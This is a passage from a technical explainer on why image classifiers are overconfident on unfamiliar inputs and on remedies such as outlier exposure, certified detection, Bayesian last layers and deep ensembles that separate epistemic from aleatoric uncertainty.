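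This evidence concerns covariate shift, so it isn't a direct test of a digit classifier on shoes. The drift can also be far from complete. A CIFAR-10 network's 72% confidence on scenes is lower than its usual confidence, but still far above the 10% of a uniform prediction over ten classes.

A classifier can be very confident on unfamiliar images even if its predictions drift all the way to the best constant prediction. If 95% of the scans in its training set were healthy, that constant would be "healthy" with 95% confidence. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) raises a similar concern, that people may be less suspicious of a plausible constant than of a visibly extreme prediction.

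### Corruption, scaling and adversarial changes

Kang and colleagues reported two exceptions to their rule. One was adversarial digits, which they made by changing each image's pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. These digits were less familiar by the researchers' measure, but the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest this is likely because the optimisation aligns the features with the network's weights.

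The other exception occurred without optimisation, in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs made the features shrink and the predictions drift to the constant, as expected. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, had the opposite effect. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

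In both cases the change seems to have added something that the weights respond to. That would also explain why classifiers are so confident on optimised noise, since the optimisation searches for whatever the weights respond to. It might also be why CIFAR networks are often so confident on ordinary noise, though confidence figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Scaling an image up, as in the ReLU theorem, increases its length in pixel space but keeps its direction, whereas corrupting it mostly changes the direction. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every logit by 10. If an unfamiliar image's logits were a tenth of the usual size, scaling the image by 10 would bring them up to that size, and scaling it further would make the network more confident than it is on familiar images. The theory of Kang and colleagues excludes this case by assuming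 that inputs have length at most 1.

Ziomek and colleagues similarly connect the drift to the input's magnitude. Their theory of very wide ReLU networks suggests that, when inputs have very many dimensions, predictions barely change while the magnitude is fairly low. Most inputs in that range may still be unfamiliar.

*Exactness at Inference* likewise treats both findings as correct, each under its own conditions. One reason it gives is that softmax outputs can't diverge, because they must lie between 0 and 1. However, the logits can still diverge, as they do in the ReLU theorem.

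### Confident mistakes behind a moderate average

An average confidence of 80% could mean that every image gets 80%, or that half get 100% and the other half 60%. A system that acts only on predictions above 99% would reject every image in the first case and accept half in the second, so the upper tail of the confidence distribution often matters more than the average.

Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, counted the errors among predictions made with at least 99% confidence. A well-calibrated classifier would get fewer than 1% of these wrong. They trained a gender classifier on faces aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. Its overall error rate rose about fivefold, from 2.8% to 14.7%, but its predictions with at least 99% confidence were 12 times more likely to be wrong.

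They found the same tendency in classifiers tested on unseen breeds of cat and dog and on unseen kinds of animal. The tendency was weaker for two collections of everyday photographs, both from Flickr. Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar images, cut the gender classifier's calibration error by 73% on familiar ages but only 20% on unfamiliar ones.

Those inputs all had a correct label on the list. Hein and colleagues also tested images that had no correct label. They chose a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, and found that 78% of house numbers also passed. The AUROC for the same pair of datasets was 0.85, which makes the classifier look much better at telling them apart.

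Very high confidence on familiar images makes fixed thresholds harder to choose. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, reports a median confidence above 99.999% for a CIFAR-10 network and 99.4% for a CIFAR-100 network. If such a CIFAR-10 network gives an unfamiliar image 99.9%, that is lower than its confidence on most familiar images. Ranking images by confidence may well identify the unfamiliar one, but a person who sees only the 99.9% would have no reason to doubt the prediction.

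The paper attributes this to the quality of the model rather than the number of classes, because on a task with 200 classes, a strong network pretrained on ImageNet also gave all the other classes combined a median probability of only 0.04%. But high median confidence isn't overconfidence if the predictions are right. Hekler and colleagues found that several recent models were underconfident on familiar images, so the newest networks don't all err in the same direction.

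### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argued in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that when a detector uses a classifier's largest logit or largest softmax probability, a low score reflects the absence of familiar features rather than the detection of new ones. Training creates features that respond to patterns useful for the known classes. An object of a new class usually contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features and its logits fall.

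As part of their evidence, they trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the known classes had about 10 such features, while images of the new classes had about 6. Other researchers had already observed that feature vectors are shorter for new classes, and this count shows that fewer strong activations are part of the reason.

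A second experiment tested whether the missing activity came from the object or the background. Dietterich and Guyer used photographs with outlined objects, treating eight classes as known and seven as new. They blurred the objects in the known-class images and left the backgrounds unchanged, so any feature that changed had to depend at least partly on the object.

They then compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit in the new-class images with its average contribution for known objects. In the image with the lowest top logit, the contributions totaled about 7.5 less than the known-object average. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall. Across all 857 new-class images, the same features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

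The detector failed on some new-class images. In the ones it scored as least novel, the familiar features contributed more to the logit than they did in the average known image. The AUROC for the whole experiment was only 0.67.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when something hides a known object. Dietterich and Guyer treated their blurred images as an extreme case of this. When they compared blurred known objects with intact new ones, the AUROC fell to 0.54, close to chance. They expected richer training to help by creating more specific features, and tested this with ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

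The largest logit was a slightly better detector than the largest softmax probability on all five benchmarks. On ImageNet with an easier set of new classes, for example, the AUROC was 0.82 for the largest logit and 0.79 for the largest softmax probability. This fits the hypothesis, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which falls when familiar features are missing.

Either score should fail on an unfamiliar image that contains familiar features. Fooling images, with their baseball stitching and repeated shapes, are an extreme example, but ordinary photographs can have the same effect. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake new classes for similar known ones. Dietterich and Guyer also expect failures when a known and an unknown object appear together, because the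 known object activates its usual features and keeps the top logit high. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately.

Models that match images with text can fail in the opposite way. *OODBench* (2026) tested two of them, CLIP and BLIP2, on whether an object in a photograph belonged to a given category. For unfamiliar examples, both models often rejected the correct category with high confidence. The familiarity hypothesis may explain this. Missing features make a classifier less confident when it must choose from a list, but can lead a model to answer "no" with high confidence when it must decide whether an object is a bus.

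## Can one network be made less certain far from its data?

Ordinary training never rewards a uniform prediction, so the most direct remedy is to add training images that have no correct label and penalise confident predictions on them. Other remedies change the formula for the class probabilities or average the predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, and some of these come with proofs.

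### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss, a method they call confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA):

average cross-entropy on training images + λ · average of ln(confidence) on noise images

The second term is lowest when every class gets 1/K. With λ = 1, half the images in each training batch were smoothed noise.

The worst-case version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), penalises the most confident prediction near each noise image Z:

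average cross-entropy on training images + λ · average over Z of max ln(confidence at u)

The maximum is over all images u whose pixel values each differ from those of Z by at most 0.3. Finding it exactly is impractical, so for each noise image ACET takes 40 small steps in the direction that raises confidence, then penalises the network for its confidence on the resulting image. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

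| Test images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

CEDA reduced confidence on noise to the minimum, but a search near the noise inputs still found images with 98.5% average confidence. ACET kept confidence low under the same search, even though the test used 200 steps instead of 40. Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10.

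Neither helped on CIFAR-100 either. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training data. Simple texture statistics are probably enough to separate smoothed noise from photographs, but they won't separate a wolf from a dog.

ACET leaves the architecture unchanged, so the ReLU theorem still applies. It raised the median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST. For CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9, but ACET still made the network less confident within the valid pixel range. When Hein and colleagues projected the scaled CIFAR-100 noise back into that range, ACET reduced the share with over 95% confidence from 99.8% to 0.0%.

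ACET's robustness is measured by searching for inputs that break it, so a better search can overturn the result. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ACET with photographs in place of noise and attacked it with several kinds of search. Changing images of house numbers by at most 0.01 per pixel cut the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.993 to 0.046. Such networks are hard to test partly because training makes their confidence nearly flat around outliers. A search that follows the slope can get stuck there, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

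### Training on real images

Outlier exposure uses real images as the stand-ins. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and continued training it with this loss:

average cross-entropy on training images + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k on auxiliary images

With ten classes, the second average is 2.30 for a uniform prediction and 4.15 for one that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others. They set λ to 0.5 for images and tested on datasets not used in training.

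For the CIFAR networks, the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. The auxiliary images needn't resemble the test outliers. For example, a house-number classifier exposed to natural images became better at detecting emojis and photographed letters.

The choice of auxiliary images still matters a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and did no better on new outliers. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier only from 0.881 to 0.896, compared with 0.972 after further training on real images. Variety mattered more than quantity. Using 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked almost as well as using the larger sample, but exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10's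 50,000 training images hardly helped.

Outlier exposure can improve detection of near outliers, which noise training did not. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) measured an AUROC of 0.873 on CIFAR-100 images for a normal CIFAR-10 network and 0.953 for one trained with outlier exposure. But the training outliers came from the Tiny Images collection, as did both CIFAR datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the duplicates, but the remaining images still come from the same source as the test outliers and look similar to them.

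Results with another collection of photographs, OpenImages, suggest that this matters. When Meinke and colleagues used it to train a CIFAR-100 network, the network's AUROC rose from 0.819 to 0.923 on house numbers but fell from 0.777 to 0.774 on CIFAR-10 images. Meinke and Hein had earlier used Tiny Images and seen a gain from 0.786 to 0.816 for the same pair of datasets.

Outlier exposure does not guarantee low confidence far from the data. Rashid and colleagues found that CIFAR networks trained this way accepted 100% of noise scaled by 10,000 at a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images.

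### A guarantee from two densities

Meinke and Hein changed the formula for the class probabilities. Alongside the classifier, they fitted two density models, p_in for the training images and p_out for a broad collection of other images. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the probability that an image x is familiar is

w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

and the combined model gives class k the probability

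p_k(x) = w(x) · s_k(x) + (1 − w(x)) / K

where s_k(x) is the classifier's softmax output. When w is near 1, the classifier's answer passes through almost unchanged. When w is near 0, every class gets about 1/K, even if the classifier is certain. The ranking of the classes never changes, so the calibration step itself doesn't affect accuracy.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions), and every Gaussian in p_out must be wider than every Gaussian in p_in. Wider Gaussians fade more slowly, so far from the data p_in becomes negligible compared with p_out. Suppose that each mixture has only one Gaussian, centred at the same point in a ten-dimensional space, with standard deviations of 1 for p_in and 2 for p_out. At distance r,

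p_in / p_out = 2¹⁰ · exp(−3r²/8)

A typical training point lies at r² = 10, where the ratio is 24 and w is 0.96. If the classifier's confidence is 100% and there are ten classes, the combined model's confidence is 96%. Twice as far out, at r² = 40, the ratio is 0.0003 and the combined model's confidence is 10.03%.

The proof holds for any classifier, including a ReLU network, and gives an explicit distance beyond which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K. Meinke and Hein measured that distance after rescaling pixel space to fit the variation in the training images, because plain pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are.

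A second result bounds the confidence over a whole ball around an image. Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images and computed the largest ball around each in which their model's confidence stays below 1.1 divided by the number of classes, which is 11% for ten classes. They then searched the same balls for images that other classifiers were confident about. On all five datasets, the search always found an image with higher confidence than the median test image, both for normal networks and for networks trained with outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure detected uniform noise with an AUROC of 0.988 when no search was done.

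The densities added little on ordinary outliers. The combined model, which also trains on auxiliary images, had an AUROC of 0.942 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, slightly below the 0.953 achieved with outlier exposure alone. Meinke and colleagues later wrote that Gaussian mixtures aren't powerful enough for complex images, so the method gives no guarantee for inputs close to the training data.

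### An extra class that outgrows the others

An ordinary "none of these" class doesn't remove the far-away problem, because its logit is a linear function of the features like all the others, and another class may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues made the extra logit quadratic:

z_(K+1) = Σ w_j · g_j² + b

where g_j is the network's j-th feature and every weight w_j is positive. For example, take a single feature g, an ordinary logit 3g and an extra logit 0.1g² − 5. At g = 10 the ordinary class leads by 30 to 5. At g = 40 the extra class leads by 155 to 120, and its lead keeps growing.

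They proved that with this extra class, confidence in an original class cannot tend to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to that of Hein and colleagues, they also proved that the extra class eventually has the highest predicted probability along almost every ray. This second result requires features that grow without limit. If a final normalisation layer keeps the features bounded, only the first result holds, and bounded logits ensure that even without the extra class.

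The network still has to learn where ordinary outliers lie, so Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 auxiliary images. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the 95% cut-off. "Benchmark" is an average over six test sets, which include other image datasets and two kinds of noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10, scaled noise | CIFAR-10, benchmark | CIFAR-100, scaled noise | CIFAR-100, benchmark |
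|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100% | 51.1% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Quadratic extra class | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 25.9% |

The quadratic term made the extra class reliable on scaled noise. The ordinary version's 20%, with a reported error of 20 points over five runs, matches one complete failure and four successes. On the benchmark, the two versions performed about equally well, so the improvement there seems to come from the extra class and the auxiliary images used to train it, not from the quadratic term that the proof requires.

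### A Bayesian last layer

The remaining approach needs no new classifier. Training produces one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings fit the data almost as well and may give different predictions far from it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, averaged the predictions over such settings using a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on their trained values. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the training objective, so a weight that can change without worsening the objective much gets a large variance. The version that needs the least computation treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the features fixed.

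For two classes, the network has a single logit z, and the probability of the first class is σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the last-layer weights are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit for an input with features φ is also Gaussian, with mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The prediction is the average of σ(z) over the logit's distribution, and this average has no exact formula.

The usual approximation replaces σ(z) with Φ(√(π/8) · z), where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a. The average is then the chance that a standard Gaussian variable ξ falls below √(π/8) · z. The difference ξ − √(π/8) · z is also Gaussian, with mean −√(π/8) · m and variance 1 + πv/8, so the chance that it is negative is Φ(√(π/8) · m / √(1 + πv/8)). Converting Φ back to σ gives

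probability of the first class ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

A larger variance pulls the probability towards 50%. It never changes the sign of m, so the predicted class stays the same.

Once an input moving along a ray reaches the last linear region, its features grow in proportion to the distance t. The mean m then grows like t and the variance v like t², so the numerator and denominator both grow like t and their ratio approaches a constant. For example, if m = 2t and v = t², the predicted probability approaches σ(2/√(π/8)) = σ(3.19), or about 0.96.

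| t | Confidence with trained weights only | Confidence with a Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.944 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.959 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.961 |

In this example confidence still rises with distance, toward a limit of 96%, which is still high. If the variance were 100t², the limit would be 58%, but confidence at t = 1 would also drop to 58%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a wider initial distribution over the weights lowers confidence, and warn that it does so on familiar data too. They chose the width to keep confidence high on held-out familiar images and low on noise.

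The proof covers two classes, but the experiments also included ten and a hundred. The Bayesian last layer cut a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on noise scaled by 2,000, from 62.5% to 45.9% on images of house numbers, and from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 test images. The AUROC for house numbers rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, so the method mostly lowered confidence without much changing how the images ranked by confidence.

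The bound can be weak, as it is for the MNIST network. The last-layer version lowered that network's confidence on scaled noise only from 100.0% to 99.9%, with an AUROC of 0.096. An approximation covering all layers, which takes more computation, lowered confidence to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973. The word "Fixes" in the paper's title is therefore too strong for the last-layer version.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* removes the constant by adding a random term to each logit, with zero mean and variance growing like t³. The ratio m/√v then shrinks like 1/√t, and under the same kind of approximation every class probability tends to 1/K. The decline can be slow. In the example above, adding 0.01t³ to the variance still leaves 91% confidence at t = 100 and 58% at t = 10,000.

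The added variance is tiny near the data, so this form has little effect on ordinary outliers. The paper therefore also applies it to the network's hidden features, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data than in pixel space. When no outliers were used for tuning, this version reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10.

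Later work has continued to treat only the last layer as uncertain. Variational Bayesian last layers, a 2024 method listed in Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey, learn the distribution over that layer's weights during training. Gillis and Trappenberg find that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that train several full networks.

### Guarantees for valid images

Two valid 32×32 colour images are at most √3,072, or about 55, apart, so a proof about the limit at infinity is useful here only if it also gives a distance at which the effect begins. The theorems about the quadratic extra class and the Bayesian last layer don't give a distance that can be compared with this range. Meinke and Hein's density theorem does, but directly limiting the effect of small changes to a particular valid image requires a bound that holds around that image.

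Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used interval bound propagation to obtain such bounds around real outlier images. The method starts with a lowest and highest value for each pixel and computes bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. If a unit computes relu(2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The bounds at the last layer give an upper limit on confidence, which training lowers for the outliers.

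Bitterwolf and colleagues reported little loss of accuracy. Meinke and colleagues were less satisfied: the bounds become loose in deep networks, so the method needs a fairly shallow one, and they put its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91%. They moved the bounds to a separate small network that estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, and combined it with a normal deep classifier:

p_k = q · s_k + (1 − q) / K

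This is the density formula with q in place of w. Since s_k can't exceed 1, confidence is at most 1/K + q(K − 1)/K. If interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 when each pixel of an outlier changes by at most 0.01, a ten-class model's confidence stays below 28% on all those inputs, whatever the deep classifier returns.

The small network also makes the classifier uncertain far from its training data. Its last hidden features are ReLU outputs, which can't be negative, and its final weights are all negative. If any of those features grows without limit along a ray, the final score falls without limit, q tends to 0 and the probability of every class tends to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues found that some feature did grow this way in every case they checked.

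The CIFAR-10 version kept 94.99% accuracy, compared with 95.01% for normal training, and detected unmodified house numbers with an AUROC of 0.983. Its guaranteed AUROC was 0.533, so no changes of up to 0.01 per pixel to the tested house numbers could bring it lower. The strongest search for such changes lowered the AUROC to 0.541, so the bound is close to the true worst case. For a normally trained network, the search lowered it to 0.003. However, the guaranteed 0.533 is only just above guessing, and none of the methods could give a useful guarantee for the false positive rate at a fixed cut-off.

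These bounds limit how far small changes to an image can raise confidence, but the starting confidence depends on whether the small network has learned to reject the image. For a CIFAR-100 model tested on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs, the small network alone had an AUROC of 0.561. The combined model reached 0.766, slightly worse than the 0.777 of a normally trained classifier with no guarantee.

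## How does an ensemble separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty?

A single network returns one list of class probabilities for each input, with no estimate of how far that list might be wrong. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore assigns a single probabilistic classifier an epistemic uncertainty of zero. An ensemble returns one list per network, and the differences between the lists give an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

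### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard procedure:

1. Choose a network and a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy.
2. Make M copies of the network, five by default, and give each its own random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order.
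4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities.

Optionally, each member also trains on copies of the images in which every pixel is shifted by 1% of its range, in the direction that raises the loss.

An older way of making members differ is bagging, which trains each member on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the N in the training set. Each example has a (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%, chance of never being drawn, so each member learns from about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and random ordering of the examples already gave enough variety.

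The procedure averages probabilities rather than logits, and this affects the result. Suppose the logit of class A minus the logit of class B is 6 in one member and −2 in another. The members give A probabilities of 99.8% and 11.9%, which average to 55.8%. Averaging the logit differences instead would give 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88.1% for A. Far from the training data, where a ReLU network's logits can become enormous, one extreme member could dominate an average of logits. In an average of probabilities, each of the M members can contribute at most 1/M to the probability of a class.

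### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a list of probabilities p₁ to p_K, in bits, is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all K classes are equally likely. For an ensemble with member predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᴹ⁾ and average prediction p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, the mutual information, as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Three ensembles of two members show how the split behaves when there are two classes:

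| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Average member entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two ensembles both have an average prediction of 50/50, so the average alone can't distinguish them. In the first, each member's own prediction is close to 50/50. In the second, each member puts nearly all its probability on one class, but the class differs between members, so almost all the entropy counts as epistemic. The third ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, even if both members are wrong, because mutual information reflects missing knowledge only when it makes the members' predictions differ.

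The name comes from information theory. When someone picks a member of the second ensemble at random and draws a label from its prediction, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about the label if we don't know which member they picked, and 0.08 bits if we do. The 0.92-bit difference is the information that the member's identity gives about the label. It can't exceed the information needed to identify the member, so five members can produce at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, although total uncertainty over ten classes can reach log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

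The split also explains why a single network's entropy doesn't reliably indicate whether an input is unfamiliar. If an ensemble has the same total uncertainty for an ambiguous digit and a shoe, but higher mutual information for the shoe, then the average member entropy must be lower for the shoe. At least one member is therefore more certain about the shoe than about the digit, and someone who deploys a single network might deploy that one. Mukhoti and colleagues proved a version of this result that allows the totals to differ slightly.

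### Why members disagree away from the data

A linear classifier shows one cause exactly. It computes the logits directly from the pixels, z_k = w_k·x + b_k. For a training image x, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_k is

(p_k − y_k) x

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this vector at each step, so every change to w_k is a sum of multiples of training images. If u is a direction at right angles to every training image, then u·x = 0 for all of them, and u·w_k keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

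The simplest such direction is a single pixel that is zero in every training image, as the corner pixels are in MNIST. If preprocessing subtracts the average brightness, these pixels have a constant non-zero value instead, and their weights do change during training. But the weights all change by the same amount, so the initial differences between them remain.

In the directions that the training images do cover, the members tend to converge, because a linear classifier's loss has no separate local minima. Suppose each input has two values, and the second is zero throughout training. Both members learn a weight of 2 for the first value, but their starting weights for the second were 0.5 and −0.8. With these as the weights of the logit gap between classes A and B, they give the following predictions:

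| Input | Member 1, probability of A | Member 2, probability of A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 92.4% | 76.9% | 0.03 |
| (1, 10) | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.98 |

Both members become nearly certain as the input moves away from the data, as the ReLU theorem predicts for a single network, but they disagree, so the ensemble's average stays near 50%. This depends on their starting weights having opposite signs. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the five members of a default ensemble have a 1 in 16 chance of all sharing a sign, in which case they are all confident in the same class far enough along that axis.

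Weight decay can remove the disagreement. This common training option multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. The gradient of the loss counteracts this shrinkage only in directions that the training images cover. With a factor of 0.99999 per step, an initial weight in an unused direction keeps 37% of its value after 100,000 steps and 0.005% after a million. By then the second value has almost no effect on any member's output, so the members agree on (1, 10) as closely as on (1, 0).

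The same argument holds for the first layer of a deep, fully connected network, because each gradient step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by multiples of the training images. It applies less often to a convolutional network, which slides each small filter over the whole image. A filter's weights keep their starting values only along directions missing from every *patch* of every training image. On MNIST, the filter that covers the dark corners also passes over the strokes in the middle, so the strokes can still change its weights.

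### Different solutions in deep networks

Deep networks can also disagree because their loss has many separate solutions that fit the training data about equally well. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether independent training runs reach different solutions. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from different initial weights ended with weights almost at right angles to each other. This alone proves little, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions, so the paper also compared predictions on the test images. Successive snapshots from one training run mostly agreed, while the final networks from separate runs differed much more.

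They also tried methods that use less compute by producing several networks from one training run, either by saving snapshots during training or by sampling new weights around the trained ones. To compare these methods on unfamiliar images, they tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on SVHN house numbers and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five networks' predictions, which equals mutual information up to a constant factor.

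| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian around one solution, correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian around one solution, independent weights | 0.034 |

Separate training runs disagreed more than twice as much as any alternative. Like the Laplace approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues, the Gaussian methods centre on one trained solution. The network in this comparison reached only 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and inaccurate networks can disagree more. However, Fort and colleagues found that the advantage of separate runs grew with more powerful networks and harder datasets, including ImageNet. When they varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately, both made predictions differ, but the starting weights had the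 larger effect.

### Random training or limited data?

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data could reduce. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples, so it isn't obvious that their disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied both the training data and the random seed. They repeatedly gave the training examples random weights, which imitates drawing new datasets, and trained an ensemble from different seeds on each reweighted dataset. The mutual information over all these networks splits exactly into two parts. One measures how much predictions vary between seeds on the same reweighted data, and the other measures how much the ensembles' average predictions vary between datasets. For CIFAR-10,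 they used 25 datasets and 25 seeds, for a total of 625 networks.

They then fitted a line through the origin to compare the two parts across test examples. The last column shows the line's slope converted to an approximate share of the total.

| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Approximate share from seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 90% |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 77% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.37 | 73% |
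| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.66 | 60% |

The random seed contributed more to the combined estimate than the data did on all four tasks. The data's share was largest for the skin lesions, where the training set had only 900 images. An ordinary deep ensemble trained on the full data gave values that were 84% to 98% of the seed's contribution and ranked the examples in nearly the same order, so it missed relatively little of the combined estimate.

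Jain and Bates also proved that, as the training set grows, their combined estimate approaches the mutual information a full Bayesian calculation would give. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights matches the true probabilities and can be identified from the data, which they acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks.

They suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting data does. A bigger ensemble makes the average prediction depend less on the seed, but it doesn't make individual members agree, so it doesn't lower mutual information. Their measurements also come from test examples similar to the training data, so they don't establish how much of the disagreement about a shoe comes from the seed.

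### Ambiguous digits as a test of the split

Ordinary benchmarks barely test whether an ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so nearly all high entropy comes from unfamiliar inputs, and total entropy detects those inputs about as well as mutual information does. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore created Dirty-MNIST, which combines ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of labelled examples of ambiguous ones, such as shapes halfway between a 4 and a 9.

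Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues made the ambiguous digits with a variational autoencoder, which encodes images as latent vectors and decodes those vectors back into images. They blended the vectors of different digits and decoded the result to produce an intermediate shape. The paper describes mixing two digits at a time, but their released code mixes two to four.

Many blends don't look like any digit, so they had to be filtered out. Five small networks trained on MNIST classified every blend, and the code kept only images for which the networks' mutual information was at most 0.07 bits. It then drew ten labels for each image at random from the networks' averaged prediction. If that prediction was split evenly between 4 and 9, the image would get about five labels of each. In the code, the 60,000 ambiguous training examples consist of 6,000 images with ten labels each.

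The test is partly circular. A deep ensemble should give ambiguous digits low mutual information, but the filter kept only digits to which another ensemble had already given low mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the five filtering networks and trained new ones, but networks trained on Dirty-MNIST also see many ambiguous digits with conflicting labels, which teaches all of them to divide probability between classes. The test therefore shows that an ensemble can learn to recognise ambiguity from examples. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous images that the members have never encountered.

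A more practical experiment used active learning, in which a model chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next. Labelling an ambiguous digit teaches the model little, since the label is nearly a coin toss. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added the five highest-scoring images in each round, up to 300. With ordinary MNIST as the pool, the number of labels needed to reach 90% accuracy depended on the score:

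| Score used to choose images | Labels needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 245 |
| Total entropy of a three-network ensemble | 185 |
| Mutual information of the same ensemble | 155 |

They then used a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they chose images to label by a single network's entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50%. Choosing by the ensemble's mutual information worked much better. It also beat choosing by the ensemble's total entropy, by a margin that grew as training continued. Total entropy is high for ambiguous digits, so choosing by it wastes labels on them, while choosing by mutual information mostly avoids them.

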